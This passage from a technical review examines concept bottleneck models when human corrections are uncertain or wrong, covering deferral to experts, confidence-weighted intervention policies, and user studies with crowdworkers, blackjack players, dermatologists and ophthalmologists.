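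A team can test whether an existing network will respond to concept corrections by training the probe on only a few hundred labelled cases, checking it on others, and plotting an intervention curve before any fine-tuning. If the probe is accurate but the curve is flat, the later layers probably make little use of the concepts, and fine-tuning those layers is worth trying. If the probe is inaccurate, another layer, a non-linear probe or more labels may help. Laguna and colleagues warn that edits through an inaccurate probe are likely to be spurious and can make the decisions worse.

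Fine-tuning produces a new model, which may need new approval in a hospital. Editing without fine-tuning avoids this for cases that nobody corrects, because their decisions stay the same, but it brought no improvement on the chest x-rays.

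## Corrections that are uncertain or wrong

Nearly every experiment so far has used an oracle that always knows the answer, is never wrong, replies with a plain yes or no, and agrees with whoever labelled the data. A radiologist may be unable to see the edge of the joint, mistake a shadow for a spur, want to answer "probably", or grade narrowing differently from the radiologist who labelled the knee dataset. Most intervention policies also assume an oracle, because their scores leave out the chance that the answer is wrong.

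### How people expressed doubt about birds

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when the person intervening is unsure. They started with the existing uncertainty labels in CUB, whose crowdworkers marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These marks don't specify how likely "probably" is, and because each mark covers a whole concept group, they don't show which values the worker doubted. For example, a worker might be certain that a beak is not rounded but unsure whether it is dagger-shaped or pointed.

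To get fuller answers, the team built an interface called UElic. A participant sees a photograph and a question about it, such as the colour of the bird's wing, ticks every plausible answer, and drags a bar to set a probability for each. The team recruited 89 people from a crowdsourcing platform, and each answered questions on all 28 concept groups for two photographs. Their 4,984 answers form a dataset called CUB-S. Its photographs are harder than average because the team chose about half of them from those that all its trained bottleneck and embedding models had misclassified.

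The participants tended to underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones. Their answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100 percent, and 50 was the interface's default. Collins and colleagues suspect that people saved effort by ticking only a few options and rounding high probabilities up to certainty. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, though the many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple improved this result. A few were very poorly calibrated.

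Some of the apparent errors may be accurate reports. The correct values came from CUB's annotations averaged over each species, so a participant who accurately described a bird unusual for its species would be marked wrong. Manual checks also found real mistakes. Participants gave substantial probability to attributes that the usual 112-concept version of CUB leaves out, so some of what they saw cannot be entered as a correction.

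### Writing a probability in place of yes or no

In a bottleneck that passes probabilities to f, the software can write the person's probability into the concept's slot instead of a 0 or 1. In a concept embedding model, that probability is the mixing weight, so an answer of 70% gives 0.7·c⁺ + 0.3·c⁻. For a concept group, the software writes one number per option, such as 0.7 for a dagger-shaped beak, 0.3 for a pointed one and 0 for the rest.

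The arthritis example shows that the decision can depend on the number the software assigns to "probably". With narrowing and calcification at their predicted values, the logit for severe arthritis is −0.5 + 3·spur. g predicts 0.30 for the spur, which gives a probability of 0.60 and the wrong decision, "severe". If the radiologist answers "probably no spur" and the software converts "probably" to 90%, it sets the spur to 0.10, the probability falls to 0.45 and the decision becomes right. If the software converts "probably" to 70%, it sets the spur to 0.30, the value g had already predicted, so the decision stays wrong.

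Collins and colleagues found the same sensitivity on birds. Changing the probability they assigned to "probably" sometimes changed a corrected CEM's accuracy dramatically. Accuracy also fell when they spread a worker's doubt over a whole concept group instead of over the few values the worker might have had in mind.

### What uncertain answers did to accuracy

For a controlled test, the team made a task from images of handwritten zeros and ones. Each input has ten digits, each concept records whether one digit is a one, and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ controls the uncertainty, so that the concept value for a zero is a random number between 0 and δ, and the value for a one lies between 1 − δ and 1. The team also blended each digit with an image of the opposite digit in the same proportion, so the image is as ambiguous as its concept value.

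Plain bottlenecks and CEMs trained on certain labels became much less accurate when corrections were even slightly uncertain. The drop was especially sharp for CEMs at δ = 0.6. One possible reason is that, at this setting, a zero receives 0.3 on average and a one receives 0.7, so seven ones and three zeros add up to about 5.8. A task predictor that learnt to add exact 0s and 1s would therefore answer six instead of seven. One value in six also falls on the wrong side of 0.5, so this test includes wrong corrections as well as uncertain ones.

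The team then gave the models concept labels for only half of the digits. Corrections now lowered the plain bottleneck's accuracy, and uncertain corrections lowered it further. Collins and colleagues conclude that CEMs are safer than plain bottlenecks when the concept set is incomplete.

One remedy is to train on uncertain concept labels too, so that f learns from values between 0 and 1. This made CEMs more robust on the digit task, even when the uncertainty at inference differed from that in training. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, since very blurred labels carry little information about the digits.

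In the CheXpert chest x-ray dataset, about 5% of concept labels are marked "uncertain". Training on these labels had little effect, but the value written for an uncertain finding at inference mattered more. Writing 0 made the finding look the same as an absent one, and corrections worked better when the software wrote a value above 0.

Real people's answers were harder to use. Correcting CEMs with the CUB-S answers turned some right decisions into wrong ones, even though Skyline chose the questions knowing both the true species and the person's answer. Training on CUB's coarse uncertainty labels recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was much higher in a separate test with labels pooled over each species, which is unsurprising because pooled labels also reveal the species.

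### What a wrong answer costs

A confident but wrong correction does more damage than an uncertain one. In the arthritis example, the film shows no spur and the arthritis is not severe. The table compares the three values that the spur's slot might contain. The loss is −ln of the probability given to "not severe".

| Spur value | Source | Logit | Probability of severe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
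| 0.30 | g's prediction | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 0 | right answer | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1 | wrong answer | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.58 |

The right answer lowers the loss by 0.44, and the wrong one raises it by 1.67, nearly four times as much. The difference is large because g's prediction was already closer to the true value than to the false one, so the right answer changed it less.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested mistaken corrections on bird and animal data by setting randomly chosen concepts to wrong values. Models trained on clean concept labels lost little accuracy after a few mistakes. One likely reason is that a bird model has 112 concepts, so one wrong value changes only one of many contributions to the decision. The arthritis model has only three concepts, so it lacks this protection.

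Models trained on noisy labels were much more sensitive to wrong corrections, and even slight mistakes caused large drops in accuracy. Park and colleagues created the noise by flipping each concept label with a fixed probability. Accurate corrections also helped less after noisy training. On CUB, correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy after clean training, 95.7% after 20% noise and 53.1% after 40% noise. The last figure is below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without corrections.

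A small error rate can do this much damage because most concept values in CUB are false. If 20% of the values are true and a labeller gets 10% of both the true and the false values wrong, 18% of all labels are correct yeses and 8% are wrong yeses, so almost a third of the yeses are wrong. The same arithmetic applies to a person who answers yes or no about randomly chosen concepts.

Random mistakes also do less harm than real ones, which can fall on the concept that most needs correcting, as the language model's errors about knees did in the robot benchmark. Deciding whether to ask a person about a concept therefore requires knowing that person's error rate on it.

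### When an answer is worth having

Let ε be the probability that this person gives the wrong value for this concept, and suppose that g's probability ĉ is well calibrated. If the only aim is to get the concept right, rounding g's prediction gives the wrong value with probability min(ĉ, 1 − ĉ), and asking gives it with probability ε. With a cost λ for the person's time, expressed in the same units, the software should ask only if

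ε + λ < min(ĉ, 1 − ĉ)

Usually the decision matters more than the concept. Let K be the expected task loss if the software keeps g's prediction, P the expected loss after an answer that is certainly right, and W the expected loss after one that is certainly wrong. Asking gives an expected loss of (1 − ε)·P + ε·W. This beats keeping g's prediction, after paying the cost, only if

ε < (K − P − λ) / (W − P)

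To apply this to the spur, count each wrong decision as a loss of 1, and suppose that f's probability is right once it has the spur's true value. The chance of severe arthritis is then 0.38 without a spur and 0.92 with one. If the software keeps g's prediction, the model decides "severe", which is wrong in 62% of cases without a spur and 8% of cases with one:

K = 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.46

The same calculation gives P = 0.29 and W = 0.71. If asking has no downside, an answer about the spur is worth having when the person errs less than 40% of the time. If asking twenty questions is as bad as making one wrong decision, the limit falls to about 29%.

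The table gives the highest tolerable error rate for each concept, with no cost for asking.

| Concept | g's prediction | To get the concept right | To get the decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur | 0.30 | 30% | 40% |
| Narrowing | 0.90 | 10% | 20% |
| Calcification | 0.50 | 50% | never worth asking |

The two aims conflict most over calcification. g's prediction of it is only a guess, so almost anyone's answer would improve the concept list, but no answer would change the decision.

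The error rate also has to come from cases like the one being corrected. A radiologist might misjudge 5% of spurs overall but 45% of those on blurred films where g's predictions are also uncertain, which are the films an uncertainty policy would send her. Collins and colleagues raise this problem and note that even an expert cannot act as an oracle when a feature is hidden.

Overwriting g's prediction gives the person's answer full weight even when it is wrong. If the person's mistakes are independent of g's, Bayes' rule can instead combine the answer with the prediction. It multiplies the odds of a spur by (1 − ε)/ε after a "yes" and divides them by that ratio after a "no", where ε is the person's error rate. For a radiologist who errs 10% of the time, "yes" raises the spur's value from 0.30 to 0.79 instead of 1. If she is wrong, the probability of severe arthritis rises to 0.87 instead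 of 0.92. At an error rate of 40%, "yes" raises the spur's value only to 0.39, so an unreliable answer does little harm. This method requires a good estimate of ε and an f that accepts probabilities. The independence assumption fails if an artefact misleads both g and the radiologist.

### Learning when to defer

Most work on corrections relies on the person to notice when one is needed. People can do this to some extent. In the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants intervened less often when the model's concepts were right. Another approach, called learning to defer, trains the model to hand over the concepts that the person is more likely than the model to get right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) brought it to concept bottlenecks in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*.

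In a deferring concept bottleneck model (DCBM), each concept has its own classifier with an extra output that means "defer". For a yes/no concept, the outputs are present, absent and defer. When "defer" scores highest, the software uses the person's answer, whether or not it is right. The classifier for the final label can also defer to a person.

Training needs the true value k of each concept or label and the person's answer h for the same case. Let Ψ(j) be −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to output j. For each concept and for the label, the loss is

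Ψ(k) + (1 − λ)·[h = k]·Ψ(defer) + λ·[h ≠ k]·Σⱼ Ψ(j)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the ordinary outputs. The first term trains the classifier to predict the true value. The second rewards deferring when the person was right. The third applies when the person was wrong and pushes the classifier towards making its own prediction. λ, between 0 and 1, is the penalty for deferring.

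This loss leads to the first rule above. If the person is right with probability a, the ideal classifier gives its outputs probabilities in proportion to these weights:

- present: ĉ + λ·(1 − a)
- absent: 1 − ĉ + λ·(1 − a)
- defer: (1 − λ)·a

"Defer" has the largest weight exactly when ε + λ < min(ĉ, 1 − ĉ), where ε = 1 − a is the person's error rate. For the spur, with ĉ = 0.30 and λ = 0, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time gives weights of 0.30 for "present", 0.70 for "absent" and 0.90 for "defer", so the model defers. If she is right only 60% of the time, the weight for "defer" is 0.60 and the model answers "absent" itself.

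The classifier learns a from the image, so it can defer to her on clear films but not on blurred ones. Nobody has to estimate her error rate separately, but she has to label training cases whose true values are already known.

Pugnana and colleagues proved that minimising the loss also minimises the number of mistakes plus deferral costs if the classifiers share no parameters and the task loss does not influence the concepts. They therefore trained an image encoder first, froze it, and fitted the classifiers to its outputs.

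#### Results with perfect and imperfect people

The first test used artificial data and simulated people who were always right. With a deferral cost below 0.05, the model deferred every decision to the person and was always correct. At 0.05 it made about 30% of the decisions itself, and at 0.15 about 83%. Accuracy fell as the deferral cost rose but stayed above that of a bottleneck that could not defer.

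The next test used CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from real people. The 16 concepts could not separate some classes, such as cats and deer. No human concept labels existed, so the simulated person always answered concepts correctly. With no deferral cost, the DCBM reached 98.4% accuracy while deciding 82% of the images itself. It reached 91.9% when it could defer only the label and 90.7% when it could defer only concepts, so the two kinds of help complemented each other. An ordinary network that could defer reached 94.7%. At a deferral cost of 0.5, the ordinary network did better than the DCBM, 87.8% to 82.9%, because the DCBM had to rely on its incomplete concepts.

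Pugnana and colleagues simulated a person on CUB who was always right about the species but sometimes wrong about the concepts, basing the concept answers on the doubt that CUB's annotators had recorded. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and a model that could defer concepts was no more accurate than one that could defer only the species. When the concept predictor g is already right about 95% of the time, only a very reliable person can improve on it. The experiments that established the benefit of concept corrections on CUB used an oracle, and this result suggests that much of that benefit depends on the oracle's perfect answers.

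Deferring concepts could still help with individual photographs. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to a simulated person. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was barely visible. The simulated person got some of the five wrong, but the answers still corrected the predicted species.

The DCBM loss adds up mistakes over all the concepts and the label, so a concept that barely affects the decision counts as much as one that settles it. As a result, a DCBM would readily defer a minor concept like calcification. Pugnana and colleagues also assume a single expert and treat the concepts as independent. They penalize deferring a concept as much as deferring the whole decision, though they note that a concept should be easier for a person to judge than the final label.

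### Using the person's own confidence

Learning to defer estimates reliability from past answers. A simpler method uses the person's stated confidence, as in the policy of Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou described earlier. It ranks concept i by a weighted sum,

k₁·Uᵢ + k₂·Iᵢ + k₃·γᵢ

Uᵢ is g's uncertainty, measured by running the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off. Iᵢ is the concept's predicted value times the sum of its absolute weights in f, and γᵢ is the person's confidence. Because γᵢ can differ between people, a model could send one question to a histopathologist who specialises in that tissue and another to a colleague.

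Because the three terms are added together, low confidence makes a question less likely to be chosen but never rules it out. A concept with a large weight in f can still come first when the person is guessing. The software uses confidence only to choose the question. The answer then replaces the prediction and is treated as certain, however hesitant the person was.

Turning confidence into an error rate would fix both problems, since ε can be used in the rule for asking and in the Bayes update. But people overestimated large probabilities in CUB-S, so software that took "100% sure" literally would set ε to 0 and treat the answer as certain. Collins and colleagues suggest correcting each user's stated probabilities with a few examples of that user's past answers, but they left this to future work.

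### Models that respond more also lose more

With a linear f, the same weight determines how strongly the model responds to both right and wrong corrections. In the arthritis example, the right answer about the spur lowers the logit by 0.9 and the wrong one raises it by 2.1. Doubling the weight from 3 to 6 would double both effects. Training a model to respond strongly to corrections can therefore make it more vulnerable to wrong ones, which fits the sharp fall in IntCEM's accuracy when its corrections are false.

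*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports this pattern on birds, animals and faces. It compares a plain bottleneck, a CEM and a bottleneck trained with an extra loss that sorts the image network's internal filters into groups, ideally one per concept. The bottleneck with the extra loss scored highest on representation integrity, which measures how cleanly the filters divide by concept. It gained more than the CEM when every concept was set to its true value and lost more when every concept was set to a false one.

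The study considers two explanations: that less information bypasses the concepts in this model, and that the model's bottleneck simply has more capacity. It rejects the second because greater capacity would not make false values more harmful. This is not a strong argument, because a task predictor that draws more information from the concepts, for whatever reason, would be harmed more by false values.

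The plain bottleneck's results also fit poorly with a link between integrity and responsiveness. It gained at least as much from true values as the model with the extra loss, although its integrity score was lower on all three datasets. On faces, its integrity score was even lower than that of the CEM, which gained less. Whether a model has a route around the concepts explains these results at least as well as its integrity score does. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the authors claim only an association.

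An intervention curve drawn with perfect answers favours the model that responds most to corrections. If right answers lower the average loss by G, wrong ones raise it by H, and people err on a fraction ε of the answers, the expected gain is (1 − ε)·G − ε·H. A model with G = 0.4 and H = 1.2 has a higher expected gain than one with G = 0.2 and H = 0.3 if people err on 5% of the answers, but a lower one if they err on 20%. A team choosing between models can compare them by adding false answers to the simulated corrections, at the rate and on the concepts where its own users make mistakes.

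## What happened when people made the corrections

Simulations of corrections, even those that include wrong answers, assume that somebody answers. Real users can also ignore the concept list, change a correct entry, or overrule the model's decision without changing its concepts. Only a few experiments have let people do these things.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues, in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 participants in total. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a task the researchers chose because it is familiar and its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion. In the other, they judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, chosen as an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easy to see,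 such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

Each model had six concepts, three pointing to each class, and a linear f trained on true concept values. The researchers removed the senders' addresses from the emails because participants could have ignored the concepts if they saw a suspicious address.

Participants were in one of four groups. One group had no support, and another saw only the model's label. A third group also saw the six concepts as boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth group could also click the boxes to change them, which updated the label. Everyone classified ten items without feedback, and the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

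The table gives the participants' accuracy. The first three values in the last column are calculated from the other bird columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

| Condition | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
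| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

On the emails, all three supported groups were significantly more accurate than the group without support, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On the birds, only the two concept groups were significantly more accurate than the group without support. Neither was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so the bird result is weak evidence that concepts help more than a label alone.

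The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so the best groups beat it by only three points. Support helped people when the model was right and seems to have hurt them when it was wrong, although none of the drops in the last column was statistically significant. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the label. That difference just reached significance (p = 0.047) and did not appear on the birds.

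Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of participants from the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% from the email experiment. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support. To fill that group, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. Analysing only those 400 gave the same results, but it does not correct for the uneven exclusions. If the checks removed careless people, the remaining unsupported group was unusually attentive, and the experiment may understate the benefit of support.

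### What the participants edited

People who could edit the concepts made an average of 6.9 edits over the ten emails and 9.6 over the ten birds. In the emails, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. For the birds, they changed 33% and 5%. So people could often tell which concepts were wrong, but they left at least two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged.

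Even if people rarely change a right entry, many of their edits can be needless, because most entries are right. Suppose that one of the six bird concepts is wrong. On average, people change 0.33 wrong entries and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 right ones, so more than 40% of the changed entries were already right. At the email rates, the share would be about two thirds.

Some of these edits were probably experiments, since the instructions invited people to explore whether the label would change. Others may reflect reasonable disagreement. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the selected items, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels.

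The interface also gave two of the bird concepts the wrong names. The detectors had learnt "brown crown" and a yellowish nape from CUB's labels, but the interface called these "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". A crest is a raised tuft of feathers, and the eyebrow and nape are different parts of the bird, so a participant who answered truthfully was describing a different feature from the one the detector had learnt.

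About a third of the people who could edit never did so, 31 of 87 for the emails and 30 of 86 for the birds.

Editing had little effect on trust, and overall trust scores did not differ between the groups with AI support. However, people who edited at least once agreed less that the system could beat a novice than people in the label-only group did. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. Seeing the model's concept mistakes may have lowered their ratings, but people who already doubted the model may also have been more likely to edit.

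In an exploratory analysis of the bird cases where the model's label was right, people who could only view the concepts tended to reject that label more often as the number of concept mistakes increased. This trend did not appear among people who could edit the concepts. The difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the trend in the viewing group was not significant by itself.

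### What randomisation can and cannot support

The most direct test of whether editing helped compares people who could edit the predicted concepts with people who could only see them. Editing added one percentage point on the bird task and nothing on the email task, and neither difference was significant.

Bogani and colleagues also report two comparisons that make editing look better. On the birds, people were right on 88% of the items where they edited a concept and on 79% of the others. When the researchers excluded people who never edited, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than with the label only (p = 0.049). Neither comparison is randomised, because people chose whether to edit. Those who did may have been more motivated. They may also have edited the photographs where they could see the features clearly, or decided on the species first and then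 changed the boxes to match.

The researchers acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the improvement, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because dropping participants who made no edits from the email experiment did not produce a comparable gain. This argument is partly convincing, but their supplementary tables weaken it. The email group also improved, though by less. Dropping the non-editors raised the odds of a right answer, relative to no support, from 1.98 to 2.69 times on the birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 times on the emails. Motivation may also matter more for an unfamiliar bird than for an email.

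The difference between items with and without edits is harder to explain by motivation, because it held among people who had edited at least once and the statistical model allowed for differences between people and between photographs. The researchers still cannot separate the effect of an edit from a person's reasons for making it.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models help most when users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to identify and people are willing to edit. The first two conditions come from comparing two experiments that differed in many ways. The experiments also differed in how much corrections could improve the model, which may matter as much as the differences they name. True concept values raised the bird model's accuracy on its 59 test photographs from 81.4% to 100%, but raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%. Even perfect corrections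 could therefore hardly improve the email model on average, so fuzzy concepts and familiar emails may have had little to do with the lack of a gain from editing.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. A model recommended a move based on concepts such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Half of the players had a model that recommended the best move 99% of the time, and the rest had one that did so 81% of the time because it had been trained on cards whose aces and sevens looked different.

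Some players saw only the recommendation, some also saw the concepts, and some could edit the concepts with sliders. A fourth version added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the model. The table gives the share of games in which players chose the best move, excluding the groups with saliency maps.

| Condition | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
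| Recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts editable, player never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts editable, player edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing the concepts improved play (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Players who edited were not significantly more accurate than those who could have edited but did not. With the accurate model, players who could edit, whether or not they did, had a combined average between 83.8% and 86.6%, below the 91.0% of players who could only see the concepts. Each group had 13 players, so chance could easily account for that gap.

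In the second study, 12 doctors, both consultants and trainees, with expertise in dermatology classified ten skin images as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They used a SkinCon model that was right on 70% of those images. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

Many people again made no edits. Seven of the 12 doctors edited concepts, as did 23 of the 52 players who could. Furby and colleagues separated corrections, in which someone moved a concept once to a value near 0 or 1, from adjustments, such as trying intermediate values or moving the same slider repeatedly. Two thirds of the players' 243 edits and about half of the doctors' 93 were adjustments. In 60 cases, players returned the slider close to its starting point. People made fewer edits as they got used to the model, but players kept making about two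 edits on games where the blackjack model had a concept wrong.

The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the model's own decisions improved only in the study with the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that the models weigh concepts differently from people. Few edits changed the model's label, only 14 of the doctors' 93 and 29 of the players' 243. The problem may lie in the model, since an oracle's corrections also raised the error of some of the models that Shin and colleagues trained on SkinCon.

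#### Agreement is a poor measure of trust

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model's label as a sign of trust. Players agreed with the model in 86.7% of the cases in which they edited concepts and 77.1% of the others, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. The researchers warn of over-trust. However, they counted a player as agreeing if his choice matched any label the model gave before, during or after the edits, so edited cases had more labels to match. A player could also adjust the sliders until the model recommended the move he already preferred, which would raise agreement without raising trust.

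The doctors showed the opposite pattern, agreeing with the model on 81.8% of the images they left unedited but with its first label on only 65.6% of those they edited. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that editing helped doctors calibrate their trust. A simpler explanation is that doctors edited the concepts when they already disagreed with the model's diagnosis.

#### The limits of these studies

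Bogani and colleagues criticise the blackjack study for its small groups, its lack of a group without support, a task unlike the usual uses of concept models, and sliders for concepts that are either true or false. Accuracy was 74.4% in the first game, which every player played without the model, but players also had the least practice then. The dermatology study had no group without support, none that saw only the label, and none that could see but not edit the concepts, so it cannot separate the effects of the label, the concepts and the edits. Furby and colleagues add that the doctors lacked the patient's history and the several high-quality images they might expect in a clinic.

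Results from related systems are mixed. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommendation tool whose accuracy improved by 20–47% when people edited its concept values. In another study they cite, people labelled 72.7% of images correctly if they could choose which part of an image a model focused on, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

### Eye doctors at a Beijing hospital

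The largest reported gain comes from a clinical study. In *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a model that distinguishes three kinds of tumour at the back of the eye. GPT-4 extracted the concepts from medical reports, and two senior specialists revised them. Doctors in the study saw the concepts the model had scored highest for a patient and could adjust the scores.

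Six junior ophthalmologists improved from 51.9% to 65.5% accuracy with the model, while two senior specialists stayed at 91.4%. The 42% improvement for juniors claimed in the abstract is the relative gain in their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. Their F1 score rose 16 percentage points, from 38.5% to 54.7%.

The study had no group that could see the concepts without adjusting them, so the gain may come entirely from seeing them. The doctors also judged the cases alone first and then again with the concepts, and a second look may itself help. Even with the model's help, the juniors' F1 score was far below the 91.0% that the model achieved alone, so on average they would have done better by accepting its diagnosis. The seniors also scored below the model, at 84.6% alone and 85.7% with its help.

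None of these experiments followed people using such a model in their daily work.

### How many concepts people will check

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) divided 125 online workers into four groups and showed them photographs of scenes. Three groups received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. They then used scores computed from their answers to guess which of four classes a model had predicted. The fourth group guessed from example images instead of concepts.

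| Concepts listed | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more. The time works out to 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept, including the final guess, compared with the 0.7 seconds that Shin and colleagues estimated from CUB's records. If time kept growing at the same rate, checking all 112 bird concepts would take well over two minutes per photograph.

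When the workers could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. But recognition was already falling between 8 and 16, and the figures show no threshold at 32, so 32 is better treated as an upper limit than as a target.

Checking a list that a model has already filled in may be faster than filling one in from scratch, but it may also encourage people to accept the model's entries. The workers in this study had no prefilled list. When doctors and blackjack players could choose what to edit, those who edited changed only about two and a half concepts per case.

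### How people compare with an oracle

The sparrow experiment allows the most direct comparison between oracle and human corrections. An oracle that supplied all six true values raised the model's accuracy by 18.6 percentage points. Letting people edit the same six concepts, rather than only see them, raised their accuracy by one point.

The two figures measure slightly different things, because the first is the model's accuracy on its whole test set and the second is the accuracy of a person who makes the final decision on ten selected photographs. The oracle was also unusually powerful. The researchers chose concepts whose CUB labels differ between the two species, so any one of the six true labels reveals the answer.

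People fell short partly because they corrected only a third of the wrongly predicted concepts and changed some of the correct ones. They could also keep their own answer whatever the corrected model predicted.

Medical studies still often report gains from oracle corrections. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced a cancer-imaging model's wrong concepts with the true ones and improved its diagnosis AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper notes that this assumes knowledge of which predictions are wrong, and it calls for tests with radiologists. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* simulates a clinician by replacing every predicted concept for a skin lesion with its true value. Accuracy improved on all its datasets, but the simulation assumes a clinician who catches every mistake and has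 unlimited time.

### Designing for people who may not edit

Before building an editing interface, a team can replace the predicted concepts with the true ones on test cases. If accuracy barely rises, as with the email model, people's corrections cannot add much either, and showing the concepts without editing may be enough. If accuracy does rise, showing them without editing is still cheaper, and a team can stay with that until a trial shows that editing adds a benefit.

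When corrections are worth having, the interface should probably prompt people for them. In all these experiments, people had to decide whether to edit and which concepts to change. Software could instead use an intervention policy to pick two or three concepts and have people check each one. None of the studies tested this, but it would address both the third of users who never edited and the wrong entries that the others overlooked. The remaining concepts can stay in an optional list.

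The answers offered should match the concept. For a striped chest, yes and no work better than a slider, and a "can't tell" option lets the software keep the model's prediction for that concept. People also need a way to confirm a predicted concept. In Bogani and colleagues' interface, clicking a detected concept set it to fully absent, and clicking it again restored the original value. Someone who was certain of a concept that the model had only weakly detected could not strengthen it.

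The names and definitions must describe what the detector learnt. Having several people label the same cases is a quick way to test this. If they disagree as often as the researchers did about the emails, the definitions need revising before anyone can treat an edit as a correction.

Because many edits are experiments, the software should distinguish trying a value from correcting one. This matters most in systems that store corrections and reuse them on later cases, since they could otherwise save an experiment as a correction. Showing the label before and after each change, with an undo button, would let people explore safely.

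A pilot can randomly assign users to see only the label, see the concepts, or see and edit the concepts, and compare each group's accuracy with the model's. Bogani and colleagues needed about 85 people per group, with ten items per person, to have an 82% chance of detecting a small effect. The analysis should include users who never edit, because a deployed system will have them too.
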